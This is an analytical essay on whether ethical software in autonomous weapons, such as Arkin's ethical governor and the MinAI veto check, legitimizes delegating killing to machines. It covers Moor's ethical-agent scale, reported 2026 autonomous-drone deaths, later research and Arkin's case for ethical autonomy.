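# Whether building ethical reasoning into weapons legitimizes delegating killing to machines

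## Delegating killing, and the degrees of machine ethics

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them. Critics of these weapons raise the legitimation worry. They fear that building ethical reasoning into the weapons will make it seem acceptable to leave killing to machines and will let the people responsible distance themselves from it. Defenders give the protection reply, that a limited ethical capacity, such as software that cancels an unlawful attack, can only reduce the wrongful harm a weapon does.

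The dispute took shape around the work of the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who in the late 2000s designed an "ethical governor", software that checks each proposed lethal action against coded laws of war before the weapon carries it out. The two sides disagree about delegation, which means letting a machine choose whom or what to attack, and when. Some of their disagreement arises because people use the words "autonomous", "ethical" and "legitimize" loosely.

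### What an autonomous weapon is

Most current definitions of autonomous weapons resemble one that the US Department of Defense adopted in 2012. As the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2016) explains in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, the department considers a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator. This includes some weapons that a human supervisor can override. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or the specific groups of targets, that a person has already selected.

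The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), a humanitarian organization with a mandate to promote the laws of war, defines autonomous weapons in nearly the same words. It adds that the user cannot determine in advance exactly who or what the weapon will hit, because after activation, something in the environment that matches a general target profile triggers the strike. The user still decides to launch the weapon, roughly where, and against what kind of target, but the machine determines the rest.

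The category of autonomous weapons has no clear boundary. If a homing munition "selects" its target, Horowitz notes, then autonomous weapons have existed since the Second World War. The United States and more than two dozen other militaries defend ships and bases against incoming missiles and aircraft with close-in weapon systems, which an operator can switch to an automatic mode when threats arrive faster than a person can shoot at them. Israel's Harpy, a missile that loiters until it detects a certain type of radar and then destroys it, is arguably already fully autonomous. Countries have used close-in systems for decades without opposition, which suggests that autonomy alone does not trouble people. They object when the targets are human beings, or when the weapon searches for targets in places where civilians live.

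### The rules an attack has to meet

Anyone who wants to build the laws of war into a machine has to start with distinction, which the ICRC describes as the duty to distinguish civilians and civilian objects from combatants and military objectives. For example, an artillery crew may shell an ammunition depot but not the apartment block across the road.

Proportionality limits attacks even on lawful targets. A commander may not cause civilian harm excessive compared with the military advantage he expects. If the only way to destroy a single parked army truck is a bomb that would bring down an apartment building full of people, he has to leave the truck alone.

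The law also protects combatants who are out of the fight because they are wounded, sick or have surrendered, and it forbids commanders to order that there be no survivors, which is called denying quarter. In a working paper for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, the ICRC (2026) warned that such weapons put these combatants at risk and could lead to violations of the ban on "no quarter". Horowitz describes a related case that the law does not fully cover. A human soldier might hold fire on a lawful target who looks about to surrender, while a robotic soldier would follow its order and kill him. So a machine that obeyed every coded rule could still kill someone whom a person would have spared.

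Rules of engagement are a military's orders to its forces about when, where and against whom they may use force. They change from mission to mission and are often stricter than the law. A patrol at a checkpoint may have to fire a warning shot at an approaching car even when the law allows it to shoot at the driver straight away.

### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

A weapon could obey these rules in very different ways, and the word "ethical" does not distinguish between them. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, the philosopher James Moor sorted machines by how their conduct relates to ethics, and writers on ethical weapons still use his scale.

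Ethical impact agents are machines whose actions have ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. Moor's example is a digital watch that helps its owner get to appointments on time. The consequences can be bad, and they can change. Moor imagines a program with the millennium bug that compares dates correctly until 2000 and does damage afterwards.

Implicit ethical agents have safety or moral constraints in their design and do not reason about them. A cash machine must hand out the right amount of money, so it checks the available funds and often limits daily withdrawals. Aircraft carry devices that warn pilots when they fly too near the ground. Moor describes these as designed reflexes, a kind of built-in virtue.

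Explicit ethical agents represent general principles, interpret them to fit the situation, and can work out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Moor thinks of them as acting from ethics and not merely in line with it. His example is the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories, which consult three laws before they act. The first law forbids them to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. Moor does not think much of the laws, because a robot that took the first one seriously might have to roam the world preventing accidents. He still recommends building explicit agents over the other kinds.

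Full ethical agents make ethical judgments too, but they also have consciousness, intentions and free will. Normal adult humans are the standard example, and Moor doubts that robots will become full ethical agents in the foreseeable future, if ever.

Weapons fall at several points on this scale. A landmine is at the bottom. Weight on the pressure plate sets it off, and it has no mechanism to tell a soldier from a child. A mine with a timer that disarms it after some weeks is one step up, an implicit agent, because its designers built in a limit to protect people who walk there later.

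The Harpy is harder to classify. It attacks only a certain type of radar, which rules out most civilian objects. One could call that an implicit safeguard, but the filter is there to find radars, and Horowitz points out that the missile will destroy its target whether the radar stands on a military base or on top of a school. It seems fairer to call the Harpy an ethical impact agent with a narrow range of targets.

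A weapon with an ethical governor comes closer to being an explicit agent, because its software contains the rules and derives from them whether an attack may go ahead. It is less clear whether it qualifies as one, because Moor requires principles that the machine can adjust to varied situations and weigh against each other. A component that blocks an attack whenever a coded condition fails is more like a cash machine refusing a withdrawal from an empty account. Minimally-just AI (MinAI), a narrower proposal by Jai Galliott and Jason Scholz, would be an implicit agent on any reading, because it would only recognize protected symbols, protected sites and signs of surrender and cancel the attack.

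Moor's scale measures how much ethics a machine carries, not how much people have delegated to it. A landmine has no ethics, yet it alone determines who dies and when, while a cash machine has a little ethics and almost nothing to decide. A weapon can therefore move up the scale without its users taking back any of the choice they delegated. Moor also separates competence from authority. A robot might be perfectly able to choose a person's next meal, but the person could still justifiably prefer to choose it herself. Evidence that a machine judges well in some field therefore does not settle whether anyone should let it judge there.

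### Whose morality is it?

Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who write on machine ethics, draw a related distinction between operational and functional morality. Operational morality lies with a machine's designers and users, as when an engineer programs a no-strike zone or a drone crew keeps its aircraft away from a hospital. Functional morality means that the machine itself assesses what matters morally in a situation and responds to it.

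An ethical governor can be described in two ways, and a good part of the later quarrel depends on which one a writer picks. Lawyers and engineers wrote the rules, so a writer who stresses their authorship can say that the governor only carries out their judgment, faster and more reliably than a tired soldier would. On this view it has operational morality and is an ordinary safety device. But nobody who wrote the rules was looking at the street under attack when the software let the attack through, so a writer who stresses the moment of application will see a machine making a moral decision about a life.

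In *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent*, Maciej Czyszczoń (2025) reassesses Moor's scale against current AI and keeps it as a baseline, mainly because it distinguishes passive devices from ones that make decisions. Czyszczoń regards most AI now in use, from self-driving cars to content filters, as implicit, because its moral behavior consists of safety constraints that engineers coded in advance. Explicit agents remain largely confined to research. Prototypes such as MoralDM switch between calculating benefits and applying absolute duties, but they need a complete moral description of the world, which no one has managed to write. Working out the least harmful option in a car crash may also take more computation than milliseconds allow, so real systems fall back on shortcuts, and a weapon under fire would presumably face the same time pressure.

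Moor's scale is least suited to generative AI, whose outputs can go beyond any limits its designers set. Placing a machine on the scale requires checking whether its design contains a rule, and a language model that weighs two duties against each other in fluent prose may have no such rule to find. Czyszczoń therefore wants to classify systems also by complexity, autonomy and predictability, and to examine how they work among the people who build and use them. On this view, autonomous weapons are among the systems whose high autonomy and low predictability demand the strictest oversight. The proposal is conceptual and offers no data. Czyszczoń matches the three factors to duties in the European Union's AI Act, but the Act exempts systems that serve purely military purposes, so for weapons the proposal is more a way of thinking than a legal tool.

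Czyszczoń also remarks that when a machine reliably prevents violations of a norm, its designers have passed it part of their authority, and observers begin to treat its outputs as intentional acts, if limited ones. If that is correct, even a modest implicit safeguard could change how people see a weapon, which matters for the legitimation worry. The claim is about human psychology, though, and Czyszczoń does not test it.

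### Three meanings of "legitimize"

Legitimizing delegation can mean making it right. If a governor brought a weapon's attacks within the law and decent moral limits, letting that weapon choose its targets might become permissible when it was not before. Legitimizing can also mean making delegation seem right to soldiers, voters, or the engineers who build the weapon, whether or not it is. And it can mean getting delegation approved by the lawyers who review new weapons, the bodies that fund research, or governments deciding whether to accept a treaty.

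A weapon can easily have legal approval without public acceptance, or the reverse. A defence ministry's lawyers could clear a weapon that most of the public finds repugnant. Neither legal approval nor public acceptance would settle whether it was right to delegate killing to the weapon.

The legitimation worry is mainly about whether delegating killing seems acceptable and whether institutions approve it. Some critics also argue that no amount of machine ethics could make delegation right, but that objection would stand even if nobody had ever designed an ethical governor. On the critics' account, the governor gives people a reason to stop objecting. Horowitz makes this plausible by suggesting that militaries may decide not to field autonomous weapons unless they believe the weapons can discriminate between targets and follow the law of war. If doubt about this is what holds a military back,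 anything that reduces the doubt brings deployment closer, including a reassuring label on a weapon that performs no better than before. A real improvement would also reduce the doubt, and a defender would see nothing wrong with deployment in that case. The worry therefore depends on the claim that ethical features win weapons more approval than their performance justifies.

### What autonomous weapons have reportedly done

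Horowitz wrote in 2016 that these weapons generally did not exist. By late 2026 news organizations had reported two cases in which autonomous drones killed people.

The earlier case became public on 10 June 2026, when New Scientist reported a test near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), ten quadcopters flew toward the front line with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and two Russian soldiers died. Mark Tyson (2026), in *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*, dates the test to 2024. The story appears to depend heavily on one man, the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who said of the chosen area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." Small Wars Journal calls the test a one-off and adds "if true", which seems suitably cautious given that the source makes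 drones. If the account is accurate, the lawfulness of the attack depended on people knowing beforehand that the area held only combatants. The instructions also made no allowance for a soldier trying to surrender, which is the danger behind the ICRC's remark about "no quarter".

The later case has more physical evidence. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men in their forties, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which relays a New York Times investigation, operators sent the drone toward a particular gas station, and in the last stretch of the flight it selected a target by itself, using a system that its makers had trained to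 recognize propane tanks. It failed to get around a building and exploded short of its target. Brendan Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, writes that experts believe these to be the first deaths that Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop. The evidence that the drone acted autonomously is partly an inference from its wreckage, which had a computing module and no remote-control antenna, and much of it comes from Ukrainian officials, who are a party to the war. Nvidia did confirm from photographs that the module was its own, a civilian product that costs a few hundred dollars.

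León Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, discusses both cases without mentioning an ethical check on board either weapon, and The Insider mentions none in its account of Zaporizhzhia. These omissions prove little by themselves, but the other details also suggest there was no such check. Researchers who examined the unencrypted data on the Russian module found images of the terrain and code showing which categories of object the system should recognize and attack. Nobody reports a list of things it should spare. Such a list would have been of little use on drones sent to destroy everything in an area.

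On Moor's scale, both weapons seem to be ethical impact agents, even though they use machine learning. A check for protected symbols probably would not have saved anyone in Zaporizhzhia. The people who trained the drone had chosen propane tanks as its targets and sent it to a gas station in a city, and the three victims died because the drone could not steer around a building.

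## How ethical controls for weapons are designed to work

The best-known design for an ethical check on board a weapon is the ethical governor, which Ronald Arkin and his laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology developed in a three-year project for the US Army Research Office. In his final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), Arkin described the goal as an artificial "conscience" for a robot. He hoped that robots with such a conscience might behave more humanely than soldiers under severe stress.

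The governor is one part of a larger architecture. Arkin also wanted to build ethical limits into the software that proposes attacks, to take weapons away from a robot whose attacks do more damage than it predicted, and to make a person accept responsibility before each mission. He built a prototype of the governor with Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan in 2009, and they tested it on simulated drones.

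### From a proposed attack to a list of facts

The governor sits between the controller, which proposes the robot's actions, and the part that carries them out. Arkin named it after the device James Watt used to keep steam engines within safe limits. The governor does not intervene when the controller proposes to fly somewhere, but any proposal to fire has to pass through it.

*Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2012) formally defines the set of all unethical lethal responses and requires that none of the robot's actions belong to it. If a proposed attack is in that set, the governor replaces it with an acceptable attack or with the "null response", meaning no lethal action. The governor also notifies the operator and the robot's planning software, which can then look for another way to carry out the mission.

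One module converts the proposed attack, the sensor readings, the boundaries of the mission area and any outside intelligence into short logical statements that the governor's rules can use to assess the attack, such as "target is within a kill zone" or "target is near a medical facility". The module recomputes these statements for every new proposal, so a truck that has driven up to a hospital since the last proposal is assessed again.

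The most important condition for attacking is that the robot has identified its target with enough certainty. The perception system is meant to give each object a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, and a number for how certain the classification is. Before the mission, people set a minimum certainty for each class. If they require 95 percent for combatants and a drone is 70 percent certain that a man on a roof is one, it may not attack him, but it may fly around the building for a better look.

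### Constraints that forbid and constraints that oblige

The governor then compares the statements with a stored list of constraints. Each constraint has a type, a source in law or orders, a plain description for the operator, a flag that shows whether it applies to the current mission, and a logical formula.

Forbidding constraints come from both the laws of war and the rules of engagement. Obligating constraints, which describe situations in which the robot is supposed to attack, come only from the rules of engagement. One obligating constraint in the prototype required the robot to engage enemy convoys. The system stores the laws of war in long-term memory, where changes require permission from two people, and the rules for a particular mission in short-term memory.

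An attack may go ahead only if every active forbidding constraint is false and at least one obligating constraint is true. In plain pseudocode, the full rule is:

```
WHILE the mission is authorized, military necessity exists
      and a person has accepted responsibility:

  IF the robot has identified the target with enough certainty:

    IF any forbidding constraint is true:
        IF the target has surrendered or is wounded:
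            treat the target as a noncombatant
            ask friendly forces to take a prisoner
        ELSE:
            hold fire, report, replan

    ELSE IF no obligating constraint is true:
        hold fire, continue the mission

    ELSE:
        search for a proportionate weapon and release position
        IF the search succeeds: attack
        ELSE: hold fire, continue the mission

  report status
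```

Under this rule, an attack must be explicitly required as well as lawful. A soldier may often shoot at an enemy without a specific order to do so, but the governor would block the same attack. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan explain that they want every attack to trace back to an explicit obligation because this makes it easier to establish who is responsible.

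The word "obligating" is a little misleading, because the governor never starts an attack. An obligating constraint is one more filter on the attacks the controller proposes, so if the controller proposes nothing, the constraint has no effect even when it is true. But somebody still has to list what the robot should destroy, and the governor does not check that list. If the people behind the drone in Zaporizhzhia had fitted it with a governor and listed propane tanks as obligatory targets, only a forbidding constraint, such as one protecting gas stations in cities, could have stopped the attack.

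Translating a law into a formula can also change it. One of the prototype's constraints protects cultural property, and its description repeats the legal ban on attacking buildings dedicated to religion, art or science. Its formula, however, is true whenever the robot has identified a target near a cultural landmark, so it also protects enemy soldiers standing next to the building. If this is a mistake, it makes the robot less likely to kill, but a programmer could as easily make one that has the opposite effect. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan accept that the people who write the rules and those who translate them into code would bear great responsibility.

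### How the governor weighs civilian harm

An attack that passes the constraints still has to be proportionate. The governor compares the expected collateral damage, meaning unintended harm to civilians and their property, with a number from 1 to 5 for the military necessity of destroying the target. The prototype used this table:

| Military necessity | No collateral damage | Low | Medium | High |
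|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | allowed | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| 2 | allowed | allowed | forbidden | forbidden |
| 3 | allowed | allowed | allowed | forbidden |
| 4 | allowed | allowed | allowed | forbidden |
| 5 (highest) | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |

The table's values were hypothetical, and no military had endorsed them, but its form matters because at level 5 it rules out no attack as disproportionate, however many civilians would die. A forbidding constraint could still stop an attack that would damage a hospital. Under the law, by contrast, a commander must always ask whether the harm is excessive. In the governor, people do most of that weighing in advance, when they fill in the table and when they give a target its number.

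The search for a proportionate attack begins with the weapon most likely to destroy the target. The governor goes through the positions from which the drone could release it, discards any that would break a forbidding constraint, estimates the casualties and damage for the rest, and keeps the least harmful one. If that harm is within the limit in the table, the search ends. Otherwise the governor repeats the process with a less effective weapon, and if it has no weapons left to try, it cancels the attack.

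Arkin's team says that this search follows the philosopher Michael Walzer's principle of double intention, under which soldiers should actively try to reduce civilian deaths, not merely avoid intending them. The published procedure falls somewhat short because it stops at the first weapon that passes. If a bomb would probably kill one civilian and that is within the table's limit, the governor never checks whether a small missile would have killed none.

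In the team's invented weapon data, a 500-pound guided bomb had a 90 percent chance of success against a convoy of two to four vehicles and a radius of 2,000 feet within which civilians might die. A Hellfire missile had a 20 percent chance and a radius of 20 feet, and a chain gun had a 2 percent chance and a radius of one foot. With these figures, a commander could compare the weapons. He might still reasonably prefer the bomb, since a weapon that fails four times out of five may need several shots.

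### A funeral and a convoy

In both simulations that Arkin, Ulam and Duncan describe in detail, a drone armed with Hellfire missiles and guided bombs flies a set route and may attack groups of soldiers, small convoys and tanks inside two marked kill zones. The area contains no known high-priority targets, so the necessity level is 2. The team set the controller to propose an attack on every enemy it identified, which gave the governor attacks to block.

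In one simulation, the drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral. The team had in mind a 2006 news story about the US military declining to bomb a group of Taliban fighters at a burial. The controller proposes an attack. The evidence module records that the drone has identified the target, that the target is a group of soldiers, that it is inside a kill zone, and that it is near a cultural landmark, a category that includes cemeteries in this software. The landmark triggers the constraint that forbids attacks on cultural property, so the governor blocks the attack. It also reports which constraint applied, so the human commander can see why the drone did not fire.

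In the other simulation, a convoy has stopped with a hospital to its west, a crowded apartment building to its north and a parked taxi to its south. The obligation to engage convoys applies and no constraint forbids an attack outright, so the governor begins its search with the guided bomb. Some release positions would damage the hospital, which the laws of war forbid. Others would damage the apartment building, causing too much harm for a target of this importance. The governor then finds a position that spares both buildings and still destroys the convoy. No position spares everyone, and the people in the taxi may die. The table allows low collateral damage at level 2, so the governor permits the attack.

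In one simulation, the soldiers cannot be attacked near a cemetery, however small the weapon, while in the other, a nearby hospital only limits where the bomb may fall. Nothing in the law explains this difference, which seems to come from how the programmers wrote the two constraints.

The search also varies the weapon and the position but not the time of firing. A human pilot might wait ten minutes to see whether the taxi drives away. The operator could presumably make the drone wait, but the governor has no step for evaluating a delay.

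These runs show that the logic produces the intended results when its facts are correct, but not that a drone could get those facts. Arkin and his colleagues assumed accurate target recognition, which they wrote was beyond the state of the art in most situations. They expected machines to eventually recognize targets better than humans, because robots could use more kinds of sensor, process data faster and combine views from many places. Dennis and Fisher (2018) point out in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* that the team supplied the target information up front, as part of each scenario. If the perception system mistook a wedding party for enemy soldiers, the governor could apply every rule correctly and still allow the attack.

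### The "guilt" variable

The governor acts before an attack, while another component, the ethical adaptor, responds to harm that has already happened. The adaptor keeps a number that Arkin's team calls guilt. Critics object to the name, and the team says it does not imply that the robot feels anything.

After each attack the robot estimates the damage from its own sensors and from reports by people on the ground, and compares it with the damage it predicted. If the real damage is significantly worse, the guilt number rises by:

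*guilt added = a × (β − θ)*

Here *β* is the weighted sum of the harms, *θ* is a threshold set for the robot at the start of the mission, and *a* is a scaling factor between 0 and 1 that falls as the mission becomes more important. In the team's example, each friendly casualty has infinite weight and each civilian casualty has a weight of 1. If civilian casualties exceed what the target's importance allowed, they add 50 for each step by which the robot underestimated them. Excessive damage to buildings adds 25 per step.

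The simulated robot, an unmanned helicopter, drops a guided bomb on an enemy unit and predicts no civilian harm. Soldiers nearby then find two dead civilians, and the robot detects a badly damaged building. The mission has medium importance, so *a* is 0.75. The example omits *θ*. The sum is 0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75.

This exceeds the limit for the most destructive class of weapon, and the adaptor disables the guided bombs. The robot attacks its next target with Hellfires and again kills more civilians than it predicted. Guilt reaches the maximum of 100, and the adaptor disables every weapon, though the robot can still fly reconnaissance. Guilt can only rise during a mission, so disabled weapons stay disabled unless an operator overrides the block or people review the mission after the robot returns.

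As Arkin and colleagues say, the weights are arbitrary placeholders and should not be treated as recommendations. Civilian deaths that the robot predicted and the table allowed would add at most 0.75 each in this example, so 133 of them would still leave the total below the maximum. The total therefore mainly tracks bad predictions. It also depends on someone finding the bodies, which was easy in a simulation with friendly soldiers nearby and would be harder far behind enemy lines. Even so, a robot that loses its bombs after a bad mistake seems better than one that keeps them, which is roughly how the team defends the idea.

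### The responsibility advisor and the override

Arkin, Wagner and Duncan designed the responsibility advisor partly in reply to the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who had argued that nobody could fairly be held responsible for what a fully autonomous weapon does. They thought making people explicitly accept responsibility at each stage could solve this problem.

The advisor is a series of screens that an operator has to go through before a mission:

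1. The operator enters a name, a military ID number and the date of the latest training, and the system checks them.
2. The operator selects a mission from a list that a commander has approved.
3. The system shows the mission's obligations one at a time in plain language, with related cases from the news, and the operator accepts each one.
4. The system shows any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training, and the operator accepts these too.
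5. The operator types his or her name to accept responsibility for the mission.

The advisor only then passes the constraints to the governor. The team had built part of this system when they wrote the paper, and had run a small test of it. One of the experimenters played a new user and went through two missions, the funeral and a case based on video of an Apache helicopter crew that was instructed to kill a wounded man. The advisor displayed the right obligations and prohibitions. The test did not show whether people who click through such screens follow the laws of war more closely, and the team was still running experiments on that question.

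The override lets people reverse the governor's decision. One operator at the console can immediately stop an attack that the governor has allowed, as with an emergency stop. Allowing an attack that the governor has blocked takes two people with separate codes, ideally the operator and a direct superior. The system first lists each constraint the attack would violate, and the operator has to tick them off one by one. It then reports the override to higher authorities, and the design also calls for a message to military lawyers and international authorities.

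According to Arkin and his colleagues, an override turns the robot from an autonomous weapon into an extension of the soldier, who has to accept all responsibility for what follows. They took the idea from Walzer, who thought that a statesman facing imminent catastrophe might have to break the laws of war and carry the guilt. They generally advised against using the override and suggested that it might be wise to leave it out, so that the system could only err on the side of not firing.

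### MinAI, a check that can only cancel

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, call Arkin's approach maximally-just AI, or MaxAI, and think it asks too much of a machine. They warn that complex logic about what is permissible, including proportionality, could introduce fatal errors. Their alternative, MinAI, deals only with what is impermissible.

People choose the target through the normal military process, and the weapon receives the target data from outside. As the weapon approaches, its software looks for a short list of things it must not hit, such as a red cross, a protected site or a person who is surrendering. If it finds one that the target data did not indicate, the weapon aborts the strike. Galliott and Scholz describe the constraints as hard-coded, so the software has very little to interpret.

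Under MinAI, a protected emblem stops an attack only if the emblem is unexpected. If the enemy stores rockets in a building marked with a red cross, and a commander's lawyers have approved a strike on it, the planners already know about the emblem, so the weapon does not abort. Galliott and Scholz include this condition partly because an enemy could otherwise protect anything by painting a cross on it. MinAI therefore guards against ignorance and surprise, but not against a commander who knowingly attacks a hospital.

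Galliott and Scholz want to prevent disasters such as a missile strike on a Red Cross facility and a guided bomb hitting a railway bridge as a passenger train crosses it. MinAI might well have stopped the missile. Protecting the train would be harder, because it carries no protective emblem, is not a fixed site and cannot surrender. The software would have to recognize a civilian train, and each addition of this kind brings MinAI closer to the recognition problem that Arkin's team assumed away. The article presents a conceptual design and reports no test of a weapon that uses it.

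MinAI is a veto-only check that can cancel an attack but cannot start one or choose its target. A governor without an override cannot start an attack either, but it chooses the weapon and the release position, so it can turn the controller's proposal into a different attack. In the convoy simulation, that choice put the people in the taxi at risk instead of those in the apartment building. The governor also treats some attacks as required. When an operator stops a permitted attack, the system presents the obligations he or she is neglecting, but the weapon stops without waiting for the operator to read them.

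The two designs also assume different amounts of delegation. Arkin designed the governor for robots that find their own targets. A MinAI missile that flies only at a target a person has selected would be semi-autonomous under the US Defense Department's definition, and the only choice it makes itself is not to explode. Someone could add the same check to an autonomous weapon, but the weapon would still choose whom to attack, and MinAI would only rule out a few targets.

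Dennis and Fisher count the governor as an explicit ethical agent on Moor's scale because it can justify a decision by naming the constraint behind it. That seems right for the constraint stage, but the proportionality stage does less. It handles the conflict between military advantage and civilian lives by looking up a value in a table that people filled in. The governor is therefore probably best described as a limited explicit agent.

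MinAI remains an implicit agent. Galliott and Scholz see an advantage in such a simple design because it keeps ethical judgment closer to the people who design and use the weapon. The guilt variable also looks implicit, despite its name, since it is a running total with cut-off points.

### What researchers have built and tested since

Some of the newest designs leave the machine less to judge than Arkin's did. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a "legal interlock", software that blocks any attack outside the mission plan. It also proposes recording who authorized each attack and under what legal authority. The commander and the legal officer still judge distinction and proportionality, though software may inform them. The proposal is closer to MinAI than to the governor, but it checks the attack against the plan rather than against what the weapon detects at the target.

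Other work expresses ethical requirements as numbers. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) uses an invented autonomous weapon whose rules of engagement require a classifier with at least 88 percent overall accuracy, a figure assumed for the exercise. The paper also scores proportionality, with higher scores making an attack more likely to be permitted. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether a weapon can meet the duty of distinction. Suppose a drone watches 1,000 people, of whom 10 are combatants, and its classifier is right 88 percent of the time about both groups. It will flag about 9 combatants and 119 civilians as combatants. This is presumably why the rules also require high confidence in each individual case.

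Engineers have also begun to replace the coded rules with machine learning. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut, 2026) describes a governor for a simulated robot arm, not a weapon. A language model reads a description of the task and estimates the probability that it is unsafe. The software combines this with two measures of the model's uncertainty, and if the total passes a threshold, the arm moves to a safe position. The classifier was right about 73 percent of the time and passed 419 of the 1,285 unsafe descriptions, roughly a third, as acceptable. Its error on unseen examples also grew during training, a sign that it was memorizing the training examples instead of learning the general pattern. Arkin's team had kept this kind of learning out of the ethical components so that people could inspect every rule.

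*Mechanical Conscience* (2026) places its mathematical framework in the tradition of Arkin's governor. The governor assesses one attack at a time, while this framework follows a machine's behavior over a longer period and adds up its deviations from what is acceptable in a signal called "mechanical guilt", which people can audit as it changes. The signal resembles Arkin's guilt variable but counts deviations in general, not only damage that the robot failed to predict.

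The most relevant experiment with soldiers tested a system that gives advice but cannot veto anything. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 2024 experiment with 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each watched 12 short clips in the role of a gunner protecting a patrol and decided whether to shoot a person who came into view. Some clips had labels that imitated the output of Athena AI, a commercial targeting aid, and some of these labels were wrong. The labels, right or wrong, made no statistically significant difference to the decisions.

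Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* that the cadets trusted their own eyes, perhaps because the researchers had told them that labels could be wrong. They also describe the scenarios as simple, but the published estimates make this doubtful. If the estimates come from an ordinary logit model, the usual choice for such experiments, the cadets in the clearer version of one scenario decided correctly about 93 percent of the time when the person held a rifle and only about 29 percent when the person held a camera. The cadets made plenty of mistakes that the labels could have prevented, and there is no sign that the labels prevented many. With 81 participants, the study could have missed a moderate effect. But if soldiers do ignore such advice, that is a reason to prefer a veto like MinAI, which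 works even if soldiers ignore it.

The vision software MinAI would need already exists in some form. In an interview with Riotact (2023), a Canberra news site, Boshuijzen-van Burken described systems that recognize the red cross and red crescent and detect hands raised as if in surrender. Athena AI (2023) advertises both better compliance with the laws of war and faster cycles from sensor to weapon. ASIMOV, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has funded work on measuring how well autonomous systems meet ethical standards.

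Work on the governor has mostly moved away from war. Dennis and Fisher describe how Arkin's group rebuilt it in 2017 to help people with Parkinson's disease, whose caregivers misread them because they often lose control of their facial muscles. The new version monitors conversations between patient and caregiver for signs of trouble, such as raised voices, and responds with a remark or a gesture.

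Researchers at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory built robots that simulate the results of their possible actions and can leave their own task to intercept a person heading for danger. Dennis and Fisher call this proactive, in contrast to software that only vetoes what other software proposes. They report that the Bristol group wanted its ethical software to request more options when none was good enough. This ability might prevent a fall in a care home, but a weapon that had it could reject a proposed attack as unacceptable and then look for another, so its ethical software would do more than veto.

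## The case that partial machine ethics can only protect

Defenders of ethical controls admit that a weapon with a governor or a MinAI check will sometimes kill the wrong people. They ask whether it would kill fewer of them than the weapon or the soldier it replaces. The best-known version of this reply comes from Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), and he has repeated it in later papers and talks. It runs roughly as follows:

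1. Wars will continue, and armies will use autonomous weapons in them.
2. Human soldiers often break the laws of war, and the strain of combat makes it unrealistic to expect otherwise, even of trained troops.
3. In narrow missions, a machine with coded ethical limits could eventually break those laws less often than soldiers do.
4. Such a machine would spare civilians, so engineers should try to build it, and if they succeed, armies may even have a duty to use it.

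Premise 3 does not require the robots to be perfect. In *Lethal Autonomous Robots*, a talk at UNSW Sydney, Arkin compares them to self-driving cars, which will kill some people but may kill fewer than drunk or angry drivers do. He bases the duty in step 4 on a statement by Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons. The group had called it a moral imperative to use precision-guided munitions in cities. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), Arkin thinks the same reasoning would apply to robots that protected civilians better than soldiers could.

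He gives six reasons for premise 3. A robot does not need to defend itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure of its target. Engineers can leave out the fear and anger that lead soldiers to commit crimes. Robots may eventually have better sensors than people, and they can combine information from more sources in the time available. They need not suffer from "scenario fulfillment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe, which may have contributed to the American warship Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot working alongside soldiers could also report the crimes it observed, which might deter some.

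Some of these are weak reasons for arming the robot. Better sensors could help a human gunner too, and an unarmed robot could report crimes. The point about self-defence is much stronger. A soldier who waits to see whether the man in the doorway has a rifle may die, whereas an army can accept losing a machine. Still, all six reasons concern what robots might become. Arkin called his laboratory's work "baby-steps" in 2013, and in a paper published by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA, 2017), he wrote that ethical software was probably a decade or two from use in battle.

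### What the survey of troops in Iraq measured

For premise 2, Arkin relies mostly on a report from the US Army Surgeon General's office. Harben (2007), in *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released*, reports that an Army team questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq between August and October 2006. Earlier surveys in the series had covered mental health, but this was the first to ask about ethics. Most of the figures below are from Arkin's summary of the report, and those on torture are from the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*.

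| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Would allow torture to save a comrade's life | 41% | 44% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Agreed that they would report a unit member for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

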